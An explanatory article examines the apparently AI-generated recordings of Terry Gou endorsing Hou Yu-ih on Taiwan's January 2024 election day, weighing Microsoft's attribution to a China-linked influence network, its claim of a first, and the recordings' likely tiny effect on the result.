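# The fake recordings of Terry Gou in Taiwan's January 2024 presidential election

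## What was the fake recording, and why would an endorsement by Terry Gou matter?

On 13 January 2024, the day Taiwan elected a president, videos appeared on YouTube in which a voice that sounded like Terry Gou, the founder of the electronics maker Foxconn, endorsed one of the candidates. Gou had made no such endorsement. He had been running for president himself until he withdrew seven weeks earlier, and he backed nobody in public afterwards. In *Same targets, new playbooks* (April 2024), Microsoft judged that the voice was probably AI-generated and attributed the videos to Storm-1376, its name for a network linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If Microsoft is right, the recordings were deepfakes (audio, video or images that AI makes or alters to show a real person saying or doing what they did not) and part of an influence operation, a coordinated and usually disguised effort to shape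 what a public believes or does.

### A three-way race

Taiwan is a self-governing democracy. China regards it as a breakaway province and reserves the right to use force if Taiwan formally declares independence. President Tsai Ing-wen of the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) had served two terms and could not run again. The candidate with the most votes would succeed her, with no second round.

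Her vice-president, Lai Ching-te, also known as William Lai, ran for the DPP, the party that takes the tougher line on China. Beijing called him a "troublemaker" for his past remarks on independence. By 2023 he had softened them and was saying that Taiwan did not need formal sovereignty because it already acted like an independent country (Lim, 2023, *Taiwan opposition’s hopes for a unity ticket fall apart*). Hou Yu-ih, the mayor of New Taipei, ran for the Kuomintang (KMT), which has traditionally supported eventual unification, but he spoke of deterrence, dialogue and de-escalation and left the details open. Ko Wen-je, a former mayor of Taipei, led the younger Taiwan People's Party (TPP), which placed itself between the other two, and favoured dialogue with Beijing and keeping the status quo. China had long opposed the DPP and, according to AFP, framed the vote as a choice between war and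 peace.

Lai led almost every poll, but with well under half the vote, so the KMT and TPP saw that they might beat him by combining their support. On 15 November they announced that they would run together, with recent polling to decide which party's candidate would head the ticket. They disagreed almost immediately over how to interpret the polls.

Sources differ on when the deal collapsed. The Australian think tank ASPI, in *As Taiwan voted, Beijing spammed AI avatars, faked paternity tests* (2024), gives 16 November, the day after the announcement. Taiwan's Central News Agency, in *Business tycoon Terry Gou drops out of presidential race* (2023), wrote on Friday 24 November that the agreement had collapsed "last Saturday", meaning the 18th. The later date is the better one because the agency was writing within a week of the collapse, and that Saturday was also the parties' deadline for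 naming the ticket. ASPI may have meant the first quarrel over the polling.

The talks continued on 23 November, when Hou and Ko met in a Taipei hotel and argued for over an hour on live television. Gou moderated, and former president Ma Ying-jeou attended. The next day Hou and Ko registered separately. Hou telephoned Ko to make a last appeal, but Ko did not answer, the Taipei Times reported in *Hou, Ko to run separately, as Gou quits* (2023).

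Even so, the contest stayed close. Taiwan bans the publication of election polls in the last days of a campaign. In the final polls before the ban took effect on 3 January, Lai led Hou by between about three points (ETtoday and TVBS) and eleven (Mirror Media), and Ko had between a fifth and a quarter of the vote.

### Gou's candidacy and his silence

Foxconn, formally Hon Hai Precision Industry, makes devices for brands such as Apple and Sony and is the largest private employer in mainland China. Gou gave up the chairmanship before his first presidential bid in 2019, when he lost the KMT primary. He sought the party's nomination again in 2023, but the KMT chose Hou. Gou had said he would support Hou, but in late August he announced an independent run.

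He campaigned on peace and his business experience. He promised "50 years of peace" in the Taiwan Strait, said he was running to keep Taiwan from becoming the next Ukraine, and called for new talks with China under the "One China" framing. He left Foxconn's board in September but kept a large stake, and he dismissed the idea that Beijing could use it to pressure him. His running mate was Tammy Lai, an actress who had played a presidential candidate in a Netflix series. He qualified for the ballot by petition in mid-November, while people working for him were accused of buying signatures and Chinese tax authorities were investigating Foxconn. By then, the talks between the KMT and TPP had sidelined him and his support had fallen to single digits.

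Gou withdrew at about 2 p.m. on 24 November, hours before registration closed. The only reason he gave was "the future of the Republic of China", Taiwan's official name. He said he hoped for a change of government after eight years of the DPP, which ruled out its candidate, Lai, but he did not say which of the other two candidates he preferred.

That silence made his endorsement worth faking. Voters who wanted the DPP out had two candidates to choose from and a strong reason to back the same one, since a split opposition would probably lose. Gou was famous and shared their aim, so his endorsement could help them settle on a candidate. He could plausibly have endorsed either one. He was a former KMT member, and Taiwan News noted that he was also on friendly terms with Ko, whom reporters had repeatedly seen entering Gou's house that November. Central News Agency's report on his withdrawal treated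 an endorsement as a matter of time. A forger therefore only had to persuade people that Gou had finally chosen a candidate.

No one knows how many votes Gou's endorsement could still have shifted by January. He was polling below 10% when he left the race, and his supporters had had seven weeks to choose someone else. Still, several of the last polls put Hou only three to five points behind.

Taiwanese prosecutors have since alleged that people in China were promoting Gou's candidacy well before the recordings appeared. In February 2025 the Qiaotou District Prosecutors Office, in *本署檢察官偵辦被告張○耀涉犯反滲透法案件，業經偵查終結，提起公訴* (2025), announced the indictment of a man surnamed Chang under Taiwan's Anti-Infiltration Act. According to the charge, Chinese contacts told him in June 2023 to raise Gou's profile so that the KMT would drop Hou and run Gou, with Ko as his vice-president. In August he allegedly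 held a forum and released a poll that put a Gou–Ko ticket at 34.8%, less than a point behind Lai. The charge is an allegation, and no known evidence connects it with the recordings. The alleged scheme was meant to replace Hou, while the recordings supported him, so the two would share an aim only in the broad sense that both worked against the DPP.

### The open letter

The claim that Gou had endorsed Hou began with a letter, not on YouTube. The letter, signed "Taiwan's A-Ming, Terry Gou" and dated Taipei, 9 January, asked voters to support Hou and his running mate, Jaw Shaw-kong. Taiwan News (2024) reported that it started circulating online that day. It spread widely on social media and messaging apps from 11 January, two days before the vote.

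Gou's office disowned the letter on the 11th. According to the Taiwan FactCheck Center's *【假借冠名】網傳「台灣阿銘的公開信」* (2024), his spokesperson said by text message that the office had not issued the letter and had passed the matter to its lawyers. The centre's reporter found no letter on Gou's Facebook page, where his latest post, from 2 December, was about his younger brother. Someone familiar with Gou's writing habits told the reporter that the letter looked fake because Gou did not write in such a classical style. The centre rated the letter false because somebody had used Gou's name without permission.

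By then the Taiwanese businessman John Hsuan, an old friend of Gou's and honorary vice-chairman of the chipmaker United Microelectronics, had spoken to reporters about the letter at a campaign event on the afternoon of the 11th. *Gou’s office says it could take legal action over letter*, by Wu, Lin and Chung, reports that he would not say he had written it, but said it had "passed through his hands". He had not had a chance to confirm that Gou had read it, though he believed it expressed what Gou wanted to say. Taiwan News reported that Hsuan said he had helped friends draw up the message and had not consulted Gou. The two accounts differ on how much of the text Hsuan wrote, but he did not claim in either that Gou had written or approved it.

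The office was still dissatisfied. On 12 January another spokesperson, Huang Shih-hsiu, accused Hsuan of fabricating claims that could influence the election, and reserved the right to take legal action after the vote. There is no known report that the office sued.

Meanwhile, people in the KMT were arguing that the letter represented Gou's views accurately, whoever had written it. Chou Meng-jung, a member of the party's Central Standing Committee, said that in a telephone call on 25 November Gou had supposedly told him he could not support Ko because that would only help Lai. Gou's office said it knew nothing of the call and would not comment. Jaw, whose ticket stood to gain, told reporters that if Gou had not denied Chou's account, he had tacitly confirmed it. Wu and colleagues reported that Jaw also said Gou's office might not understand Gou's position.

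By the eve of the vote, Gou's office had called the letter a fabrication, a friend of his had vouched for the views in it, and a vice-presidential candidate had suggested that the office did not know what Gou thought. Gou had said nothing, so a recording in his voice would have seemed to settle where he stood.

### How to clone a voice

Voice cloning uses AI to produce speech in a particular person's voice. Someone first collects recordings of the person talking, preferably without music or other speakers. Software then uses the recordings to build a numerical model of the voice's characteristics, such as its pitch, timbre, accent and rhythm. The user can then type any text, and a speech generator reads it aloud in a voice that fits the model, even if the person has never said that sentence or most of the words in it.

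Getting enough good recordings used to be the hard part of faking a voice, but this is rarely a problem with politicians, who regularly give speeches and interviews. The Taiwan FactCheck Center's reporter 陳 wrote during the campaign, in *【謠言風向球】選舉傳言新招! 用AI生成的政治影音 再用假帳號擴散*, that their voices are easy to obtain and to train a model on, so a lifelike imitation is not difficult. A forger can also avoid having to match lips to words by laying the fake audio over other pictures. Gou had run for president twice and had chaired a heated televised meeting in November, so many samples of his voice were available.

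The tools were also cheap and quick by then. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2024), published on election day, likened the time it took to clone Joe Biden's voice to the time it takes to toast a slice of bread. Another Taipei Times (2024) commentary, from that August, named ElevenLabs and HeyGen, companies that forbid cloning public figures without permission but tended not to police what customers made. It also cited a laboratory study in which people recognised AI-generated speech only about 70% of the time.

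Nobody has publicly established which tool was used to make the Gou recordings. Microsoft linked CapCut, an editing tool owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, to the AI news presenters in other videos.

Taiwanese voters had already encountered similar fakes. In a 58-second clip from August 2023, a voice imitating Ko's said, among other things, that people could collect 800 Taiwan dollars each for turning out in support of Lai. In a YouTube video that December, a fake Lai attacked his own party over shortages of masks and rapid tests during the pandemic and called himself by an insulting pun on his name. The content of that video was crude enough to show it was fake, whereas an endorsement of Hou by Gou was much more believable.

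### The election-day recordings

Microsoft published few details about the recordings. It reported that on election day Storm-1376 posted videos containing several fake audio clips of Gou endorsing another candidate, the same one as in the letter from a few days earlier. YouTube acted on the videos before they reached many users.

Microsoft did not name the candidate, but since the letter backed Hou, the recordings must have too. One Chinese-language source, an entry on the Taiwanese crowd-sourced fact-checking site Cofacts, lists a "recording of Terry Gou supporting Hou Yu-ih" among the Chinese fakes of the campaign. But the entry cites Microsoft's report and a news story about that report, so it is not independent confirmation.

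No published source in English or Chinese seems to give a transcript of the clips, their length, the names of the channels or the time of upload. The time matters because polling stations were open from eight in the morning until four in the afternoon, so "on election day" could mean before, during or after voting.

The Taiwan FactCheck Center examined the fake Lai video from December in *【影音變造】網傳影音「賴清德批評民進黨弊案,質疑民進黨口罩荒、快篩荒」* (2023). It reported that a channel with 25 subscribers had posted the video on 18 December, and that both outside experts and detection software had judged the voice synthetic. No comparable check of the Gou recordings has turned up. Five days after the vote, ASPI published a detailed account of the same network's election activity, which counted at least 490 YouTube videos about a single smear document but did not mention the Gou recordings.

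It is not clear whether Gou ever responded to the recordings. The trade publication CyberScoop, in *Chinese hackers turn to AI to meddle in elections*, wrote that he denied the audio's authenticity. Microsoft wrote that he had made no such statement, but not that he had denied the audio. No first-hand denial of the recordings has surfaced, and his office's denials of 11 and 12 January were about the letter.

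The recordings added an imitation of Gou's voice to a falsehood that had already spread in Taiwan, where a Taiwanese businessman had publicly vouched for its substance. Nobody has shown any link between the letter, or Hsuan, and the Chinese network. Microsoft reported that the videos came after the letter but did not report a link between them. It described Storm-1376 as a group that habitually seizes on events, such as the 2023 wildfires in Hawaii and a train derailment in Kentucky. Most likely, its operators saw a useful rumour two days before an election and made their own version, although nothing published so far rules out closer coordination.

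## How do we know that it was AI, that China was behind it, and that it was a first?

Almost everything published about the recordings goes back to one paragraph in Microsoft's April 2024 report. In that paragraph and the lines just before it, Microsoft made three claims: AI had probably produced Gou's voice, Storm-1376 had posted the videos, and the company had never before seen a state use AI content to influence a foreign election. News stories tended to combine these claims, but each needs its own evidence. For instance, a Chinese operator could have hired a human mimic, or somebody in Taiwan could have cloned Gou's voice.

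### Was the voice AI-generated?

Microsoft hedged its claim that the recordings were AI-generated. It described the clips as "suspected" AI audio and wrote that the voice was "likely AI-generated, as Gou made no such statement". It dropped the hedge only in the caption to a still from the videos.

The reason Microsoft gave does little to show that the recording was made with AI. If Gou never endorsed Hou, a recording in which he seems to do so is fake, however it was made. An impersonator could have read a script, or an editor could have spliced together things Gou had really said. Before launching his own campaign in August 2023, Gou had said he would support Hou, and if anyone recorded that promise, a forger could have reused it with little editing. Microsoft did not explain how it had ruled these possibilities out. Its endnote to the passage cites two fact-checks, both about the open letter.

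AI is still the most likely explanation. Cloning a voice was cheap and easy by January 2024, and ASPI had counted hundreds of YouTube videos with AI-generated content from the same network in the ten days before the vote. Microsoft may also have tested the audio without publishing the result. The cheap tools and the network's habits make AI a good guess for any clip it posted that week, but they don't show that these particular clips were made with it.

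Investigators have produced much better proof for other fakes. Graphika's *Deepfake It Till You Make It*, published in February 2023 by the company, which maps online communities, examines two videos from Storm-1376 branded as the work of a fictitious news outlet, Wolf News. Graphika's analysts at first took the two presenters for paid actors. A reverse image search, which anyone could repeat, then turned up the same faces in unrelated marketing videos. In one, an advertisement for freight brokers, the man introduces himself as "Mr. Cruise" and says he is an avatar. The analysts finally found both presenters on the website of Synthesia, a British AI video company, which offered them to customers as "Anna" and "Jason".

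Fact-checkers in Taiwan did comparable work during the campaign. Li's *Seeing is not believing (part II)* describes how the Taiwan FactCheck Center dealt with a video in which the US congressman Rob Wittman seemed to endorse Lai. The centre found the original, a 2022 television interview about the war in Ukraine, which somebody had dubbed with a synthetic voice. When no original can be found, specialists can examine the sound itself. The centre commissioned such an analysis of the fake Lai recording from December, and Taiwan's Investigation Bureau judged the Ko clip most likely synthetic, according to the centre's *Seeing is not believing*.

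The Gou videos would have been harder to check than those of Wolf News. Microsoft's still image shows a man in a suit at a podium, with Chinese text and a drawing of a sound wave. The audio may have played over a picture, with no lip movements to compare it with. Microsoft's *Nation-states engage in US-focused influence operations ahead of US presidential election* (2024), published two weeks after the report on Taiwan, says that fake audio is harder to debunk than fake video because it lacks such clues.

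A published forensic examination would start with the original files, which nobody outside the companies involved seems to have. An examiner would compare the voice with verified recordings of Gou, which could expose an impersonator. To test for splicing, the examiner would listen for sudden changes in background noise or echo and search Gou's real speeches for the same phrases. Detection software could then look for traces that speech generators leave. Its results are probabilities, and compression by a platform such as YouTube can obscure the traces, so the examiner would also have to report the error rate. Publishing the work would let other laboratories try to reproduce it. On current evidence, the endorsement was almost certainly false and the voice was probably AI.

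### Who runs Storm-1376?

Researchers discovered the network in 2019, well before Microsoft assigned it a number. Graphika and Meta call it Spamouflage, and Google calls it Dragonbridge. Its operators use fake and hijacked accounts to post enormous quantities of material, most of which has no political message. Butler (2024), of Google's Threat Analysis Group, reports in *Google disrupted over 10,000 instances of DRAGONBRIDGE activity in Q1 2024* that only a small fraction of the accounts push views that favour Beijing, and that Google had disrupted more than 175,000 instances in total on YouTube and its blogging service. In April 2024, Microsoft counted over 175 websites and 58 languages.

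The most detailed allegations about who might run such a network come from an American criminal case. The U.S. Department of Justice's *34 Officers of People's Republic of China National Police Charged* announced charges in April 2023 against 34 officers of China's Ministry of Public Security, the national police. Prosecutors allege that the officers belonged to a "912 Special Project Working Group", which worked from a ministry building in Beijing and created thousands of fake personas on Twitter and other sites. Headquarters allegedly chose the topics, including Hong Kong, the war in Ukraine and the unrest after the murder of George Floyd. A guide for new members explained how to open accounts with temporary email addresses and how to avoid appearing to flood a platform. The group allegedly rewarded officers who ran several personas without being detected.

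No court has tested these allegations, since the officers are believed to be in China. Nor did the department call the operation Spamouflage, or use any other researchers' name for it, in its announcement. Researchers made the connection themselves, with varying degrees of confidence:

- In August 2023 Meta reported links between the network and Chinese law enforcement but named no agency, as Fortune (2023) noted.
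- The following month Microsoft wrote that a suspected Chinese campaign aimed at Americans bore similarities to the activity that the Justice Department had attributed to the police group, according to The Business Standard's *China suspected of using AI on social media to sway US voters*.
- In January 2024 ASPI wrote that the network had links to law enforcement and coordinated with the foreign ministry and the United Front Work Department, the Party body that cultivates outside support. ASPI cited internal communications that the Justice Department had made public.
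- By October 2024 Microsoft had renamed the network Taizi Flood. In Microsoft's *Lead-up to Election Day 2024* (2024), its analysts described it as linked to the Ministry of Public Security, without setting out the evidence.

These judgements are not fully independent, because ASPI and Microsoft both drew on the American case. Meta's finding adds more independent evidence, because it could examine accounts on its own platforms. A connection with the Chinese police is likely, but nobody has shown publicly that a particular police unit ordered or made the Gou videos.

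### What ties the Gou videos to the network?

Analysts can rarely see who runs an account, so they look for overlaps with accounts already identified. ASPI found that accounts attacking Lai and his running mate had taken part in earlier campaigns against the virologist Yan Limeng, the exiled businessman Guo Wengui and other critics of Beijing. They had also spread false stories about Japan's release of treated nuclear wastewater. This is strong evidence, because a Taiwanese voter who just disliked Lai would be unlikely to own an account with that history.

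Analysts also look at working patterns. ASPI noted that the accounts tended to post between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. Beijing time. Meta had found in 2023 that clusters of accounts posted in bursts through the day and stopped for lunch and supper, as reported in The Hill's *Meta says it disrupted ‘largest known cross-platform’ China-linked disinformation campaign*. The groups often shared proxy servers, which hide a user's location, and posted identical content on different platforms.

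Some of these signs are less useful in Taiwan than elsewhere. Taipei and Beijing are in the same time zone, so posting hours don't show whether an operator is Chinese or Taiwanese. Accounts that post identical videos may be under common control, but anybody can download a video and repost it. Shared servers are better evidence, though usually only the platforms can see them.

Microsoft did not name the channels that posted the Gou videos, list earlier campaigns in which they had taken part, give their posting hours or link to an archived copy. In the same report, it did link to archived examples of the network's posts about the Kentucky train derailment. Microsoft stated as fact that Storm-1376 had posted the Gou clips, without giving a level of confidence, whereas it assessed with "moderate confidence" that the Chinese Communist Party ran fake American accounts on X.

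It is also unclear whether Storm-1376 made the Gou audio or only posted somebody else's. In the caption to a timeline of AI content in the election, Microsoft wrote that the network had amplified several of the items and had created content in "at least two campaigns" ("two campaigns" in the web version). The caption does not identify them. According to Rappler, a Philippine news site, the items that the network amplified included memes accusing Lai of embezzlement and a video in which an AI-generated woman "revealed" that he had illegitimate children.

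The recordings could also have come from another Chinese operator. ASPI identified a second China-based network active in the same election, with more elaborate personas, and held it responsible for spreading a fake paternity test about Lai. Its activity peaked on 12 January, the day before the Gou recordings appeared. It is therefore safer to attribute the recordings to China generally than to one particular network.

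Google is best placed to confirm Microsoft's account, because it owns YouTube, which took the videos down. Butler confirms much of the background but does not mention Gou. He reported that in the days before the vote the network posted thousands of videos and comments about the "secret history" of President Tsai, using synthetic audio and avatars, and he called this its largest campaign with generative AI to date. Other videos included a song telling people not to vote for the DPP. The videos he described had robotic voiceovers, stock footage and phrases that seemed machine-translated, so they were cruder than a believable imitation of Gou would be. Nobody has published the Gou clips, however, so they may have been crude as well. Li's review of the AI fakes that circulated between late December and January does not mention the Gou clips either.

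Microsoft is the only known source for the attribution, and the many news stories that repeated it add no evidence. It does fit what others have found. Storm-1376 was active on YouTube that week and campaigning against the DPP, and Butler noted that it prepares material in advance for scheduled events such as elections. Microsoft is probably right about who posted the videos, but outsiders cannot check the attribution.

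CyberScoop wrote that Microsoft had attributed both the audio and the open letter to the network, but Microsoft had not attributed the letter to it.

China's state media rejected the whole report. *Microsoft's accusation of China using AI to interfere in foreign elections 'baseless'* (2024), published by Global Times on 7 April, quoted Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University, who called the report speculation without evidence and asked why China should take the blame for a technology used all over the world. Yang Xiyu of the China Institute of International Studies said American companies were trying to discredit their competitors. The newspaper also quoted earlier statements by officials. A foreign ministry spokesman had said in January that China would never interfere in the US presidential election, and an embassy spokesman had dismissed Microsoft's 2023 findings as "prejudice and malicious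 speculation".

Nobody quoted in the article addressed the Gou recordings or suggested who else might have posted them. The complaint about missing evidence is fair for these recordings, but much weaker for the attribution of the network as a whole, on which Meta, Google, Graphika and ASPI have each published their own findings.

### In what sense was it a first?

Microsoft's claim was narrower than many press versions of it. Microsoft wrote that its threat intelligence team had not previously witnessed a "nation state actor using AI content in attempts to influence a foreign ...", where AI content meant anything that AI had generated or enhanced. In the report, this sentence comes after a remark about several groups linked to the Chinese Communist Party and before the passage on Gou. The accompanying blog post, *China tests US voter fault lines and ramps AI content*, mentions the Gou audio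 after the claim, as one example.

The claim therefore covers the use of AI across the whole election. In December, before the Gou clips, the network had already promoted AI-generated memes of Lai that counted down the days to removing the DPP from power. The memes were written in simplified characters, which are used in mainland China but not in Taiwan.

Whether Taiwan came first depends on what counts as AI content and what counts as trying to influence an election. Nimmo, François and colleagues reported in *Spamouflage Goes to America* that Storm-1376 was using AI-generated profile pictures by the summer of 2020, when it began posting English-language videos against the Trump administration. Butler wrote that its content that year criticised both presidential candidates. But the 2020 activity is a doubtful precedent, because Graphika later concluded that the network had rarely mentioned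 the 2020 elections directly, according to Axios' *Chinese-linked online network is stoking U.S. political divisions* (2024).

A Russian operation from 2020 is a better candidate for an earlier case. Its operators built a website called Peace Data, which posed as a left-wing news source, and invented an editorial staff with AI-generated faces, as Ben Nimmo, then at Graphika, explained in PBS NewsHour's *Russia 'launders' disinformation by using fake personas, U.S. writers*. The operation had links to the Internet Research Agency, the Russian "troll farm" that had meddled in the 2016 US election through social media, according to Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on the return of the Internet Research Agency* (2020). It came to light about two months before the 2020 US presidential vote. If AI-generated profile pictures count as AI content, and Peace Data counts as an attempt to influence that vote, then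 it is an earlier case than Taiwan's by more than three years.

The network's later experiments were more ambitious but had less to do with elections. In the two Wolf News videos of late 2022, the presenters talked about American gun violence and about cooperation between China and the United States. Graphika said this was the first time it had seen a state-aligned operation promote video footage of AI-generated fictitious people. Much like Microsoft's claim, this covers only what the company itself had observed. In August 2023, Storm-1376 illustrated a conspiracy theory about the Hawaii wildfires with AI-generated pictures of burning roads and houses, and posted the text in at least 31 languages.

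Faking a real person's speech was not new either. Microsoft's report describes AI-enhanced videos in which a Chinese dissident living in Canada appeared to make inflammatory remarks about the Canadian government. The videos were part of a 2023 campaign against members of parliament, which Canada's government said was probably the work of the same network. That campaign did not involve an election.

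Microsoft's earlier work is harder to reconcile with its claim of a first. According to The Business Standard, the company announced in September 2023 that it had found what it believed were fake, Chinese-controlled accounts using AI to influence US voters. If influencing voters is the same as trying to influence an election, Taiwan was not the first case even among those Microsoft had reported. The company may have been distinguishing between stirring up voters over divisive issues and intervening in a particular election. That would be reasonable, since the American memes it described from the summer of 2023 were about domestic controversies and the government of the day, but Microsoft did not state the distinction.

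The best-known earlier case of fake audio comes from Slovakia's parliamentary election of September 2023, when a recording imitated the voices of Michal Šimečka, a party leader, and the journalist Monika Tódová. Microsoft cited it in its report of 17 April 2024 as an example of how convincing fake audio can be, but did not say who had made it. Two weeks earlier, the company had said that Taiwan was the first place it had seen a state actor use AI content to try to influence a foreign election, so it had presumably not traced the Slovak recording to a state. The Slovak case shows that the Gou clips were not the first AI audio used against an election, but it would count against Microsoft's claim only if there were evidence that a foreign government was responsible.

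Some news reports repeated Microsoft's claim accurately, while others overstated it. The Taipei Times correctly wrote that this was the first time the company "had seen" such a thing. The Wall Street Journal's *China Is Targeting U.S. Voters and Taiwan With AI-Powered Disinformation* described the tactics as "among the first uncovered" to tie generative AI to a covert state operation against foreign voters, which is also defensible. AI News (2024) called it the "first documented attempt by a state actor", which Microsoft never said and which Peace Data makes doubtful. It may still be true that no state had previously cloned a politician's voice to sway a foreign vote, but Microsoft did not claim this, and proving it would require firmer evidence both that the voice was AI-generated and that a Chinese state operation had made it.

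## How many people heard it, and could it have changed the result?

The only direct evidence of the audience's size is a sentence from Microsoft saying that YouTube "quickly actioned this content before it reached a significant number of users". Microsoft did not give a view count, say how many users it would consider significant, or say how long the videos stayed up. No view count seems to have been published elsewhere, in English or Chinese.

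"Actioned" probably means that YouTube removed the videos, as it did with many of the network's other uploads that month, although platforms also use the word for milder measures. Microsoft does not own YouTube, so its analysts may have read the videos' public view counters.

A view count would miss anyone who saw a copy on another site or received one through a messaging app. Other AI-generated videos had spread beyond YouTube during the campaign. Li reports that Taiwan's Investigation Bureau found that several Facebook pages, some run from countries such as Cambodia and Myanmar, had boosted such videos. The videos then reached local Taiwanese groups that usually discussed entertainment, religion or community affairs. If the Gou recordings had spread this way, somebody would probably have sent them to the fact-checkers who had debunked the open letter two days earlier. The lack of any known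 fact-check is therefore weak evidence that few people heard them.

### How the network's other videos did

Storm-1376 usually gets very few views, comments or shares from real users. Butler published figures on all the network's channels and videos that Google removed from YouTube in 2023. Of the more than 57,000 channels, 80% had no subscribers. Of the more than 900,000 videos, over 65% had fewer than 100 views and 30% had none. The views and comments that videos did attract came almost entirely from the network's other accounts.

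These figures cover videos from the year before the election, most of them apolitical spam that people had little reason to watch, so they don't measure the audience for the Gou clips. They also don't rule out that some videos were widely watched. Up to 35% of the videos, or some 300,000, could have had 100 views or more, and Butler did not report how many views the most successful ones had.

The network has also done somewhat better when it took more care. Butler cites research by Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, on a small group of the network's accounts that posed as Americans and copied real people's posts. These accounts drew more engagement from seemingly real users than the rest of the network did, mainly on X. A good imitation of a famous businessman might also have done better than the usual spam.

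A closer comparison is the network's biggest campaign of the same election, which promoted a 318-page document called "The Secret History of Tsai Ing-wen" that falsely accused the outgoing president of corruption and promiscuity. Someone had uploaded it to Zenodo, a site where researchers share data, and from 2 January accounts linked to Storm-1376 posted about it on X, Facebook, Reddit, TikTok and other platforms. They also sent the link to prominent Chinese-language commentators, apparently hoping one of them would discuss it. The 490 or more YouTube videos that ASPI counted appeared between 4 and 10 January, before YouTube suspended all the channels. In many, AI-generated presenters delivered the accusations in the style of a news broadcast.

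Very few real people seem to have watched the videos. Butler found practically no organic engagement, even though the network also posted links to them in the comments under other people's videos. He added that Taiwanese newspapers had noted the low number of views.

The document may have reached more people than the videos. Ferenczy and Lau, in *From Taipei to Brussels*, report that it was downloaded more than 27,000 times. They do not break that number down, so it could include downloads by journalists, researchers, automated programs and the network's own operators as well as voters. Even if each download came from a different Taiwanese voter, the total would equal about 0.2% of the people who voted.

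Fake accounts also made up most of the visible audience for an AI-generated Facebook video that December, in which a presenter claimed that Lai had mistresses. 陳 found 101 accounts that had publicly posted, shared or commented on it. All but three had published their first post in the same eleven weeks of 2022, and 94 had nothing public except a profile picture. The reporter judged that such AI-generated videos were having little influence.

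The Gou recordings came from the same network, appeared on the same platform and were online for less time than many of these videos, so their audience was probably small. But unlike the others, they offered apparent news about a celebrity on election day, which could have attracted listeners.

### A rumour that travelled further

Another falsehood did reach the Taiwanese public that week. On 7 January an anonymous user of BreachForums, a website popular with hackers, uploaded what looked like a DNA test proving that Lai had an illegitimate child. The document was probably a forgery. Radio Free Asia's fact-checkers noticed that the numbers in its columns were misaligned and that it lacked the conclusion found in real reports. ASPI agreed, and blamed the document's spread on the second Chinese network, not on Storm-1376.

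ASPI counted nearly 20,000 mentions of "Lai Ching-te's illegitimate son" by fake accounts on X, Facebook, YouTube and other forums, more than 13,000 of them on 12 January, the eve of the vote. Most of those posts may have had few Taiwanese readers. The accounts posed as Indians and usually wrote about the state of Manipur. One that ASPI examined had just over 100 followers, and its post about Lai's DNA was its only one in Chinese.

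Newspapers and politicians brought the story to a wider audience. Hung, Fu and colleagues describe in *AI Disinformation Attacks and Taiwan's Responses during the 2024 Presidential Election* how it moved from X and the hackers' forum to popular Taiwanese discussion boards such as PTT and Mobile01, and then into the mainstream media on 9 and 10 January. Hsieh Long-jie, a KMT candidate for the legislature, and Chiu Yi, a former legislator, both referred to it in public, and the China Times, a Taiwanese daily, covered it. ASPI wrote that the newspaper reportedly takes instructions from the Chinese government's Taiwan Affairs Office, so its coverage may not have been an honest mistake by independent journalists.

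If Hung and colleagues have the dates right, the story was in the news two or three days before the fake accounts were most active. The accounts may have helped get it into the news, but most of their posts came afterwards. This fits the pattern described in *How Taiwan Should Combat China's Information War* by Niven (2024), the research lead at Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese group that studies Chinese influence operations. Niven writes that China increasingly lets local allies start a story and then amplifies it.

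The December video used an AI-generated presenter to make much the same accusation against Lai as the forged laboratory report, but it circulated mainly among fake accounts. The forged report did not need AI to make the news. The comparison isn't clean, since the report came out in the last week of the campaign and seemed to offer proof. But it suggests that a falsehood's reach depended more on whether well-known people repeated it than on how it was made.

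Well-known people also promoted the false claim that Gou backed Hou, but they were discussing the letter, not the recordings. No newspaper, broadcaster or politician is known to have promoted the recordings on election day.

### How many voters would have had to switch?

According to the Central Election Commission, Lai received 5,586,019 votes (40.05%), Hou 4,671,021 (33.49%) and Ko 3,690,466 (26.46%). Lai beat Hou by 914,998 votes.

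A voter who switches from Lai to Hou narrows that gap by two, because Lai loses a vote and Hou gains one. To reverse the result, at least 457,500 of Lai's voters, or about one in twelve, would have had to switch to Hou. Hou would then have won by 5,128,521 votes to 5,128,519, while one fewer switch would have produced a tie.

A voter who switches from Ko to Hou narrows Lai's lead over Hou by only one vote, since Lai keeps all his votes. Hou would have needed 914,999 such voters to win, almost a quarter of Ko's voters.

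The second number is more relevant to the recordings, since an endorsement by Gou would have appealed mainly to opponents of the DPP. If all of Ko's voters had heard the recording before voting and it had persuaded one in ten to switch to Hou, Hou would have gained about 369,000 votes and still lost by about 546,000.

A forger had reason to expect a closer race, because the narrowest of the final polls put Lai only three points ahead. At the actual turnout, that lead would have been about 418,000 votes. Closing even that gap would have required more than a tenth of Ko's voters to switch.

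Even without a view count, these numbers make it almost certain that the recordings did not come close to changing the result. If they had persuaded everyone who heard them, and every listener had been planning to vote for Lai, they would still have needed an audience of 457,500 before the polls closed at four o'clock. Microsoft described the audience as less than a significant number of users, and it would be very unlikely to say that of 457,500 people. Word of mouth could have carried the claim further than the videos did, but there is no sign that it did so on anything like this scale.

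### Did the wider campaign have an effect?

The campaign as a whole, which included the "Secret History", the DNA test and much else, is harder to judge. ASPI assessed that China's operations "likely had a minimal impact on the integrity of the election results". It gave most of the credit for this to Taiwan's civil society and some to its government. Microsoft took a similar view of the effect of AI, heading its passage on the election "AI surges (but fails to sway)", but warned that China's experiments might prove effective later.

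Lai's victory only partly supports these judgements. It shows that the disinformation campaign did not take away enough votes to defeat him, but not whether it changed his margin. Without it, he might have won by more, or by less if Chinese interference annoyed some voters into supporting him.

The DPP lost its majority in the legislature on the same day, winning 51 of 113 seats, according to International IDEA (2024). ASPI considered whether Chinese propaganda had contributed to the loss, but thought discontent over domestic policy and the cost of living was a more likely explanation. Writing five days after the vote, when hardly any research on public opinion could have been done, ASPI acknowledged that the effect of the propaganda was hard to assess and that more such research was needed.

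Some researchers object that counting votes misses much of what China is trying to do. Niven says that besides hurting the DPP at the polls, China wants to make its system of government look attractive, make resistance seem futile, and weaken Taiwanese people's trust in their institutions and in each other. On this view, a single fake matters less than the impression hundreds of them leave over the years. Someone who has seen many stories about corrupt officials may come to believe that all officials are corrupt, even after forgetting or rejecting each story.

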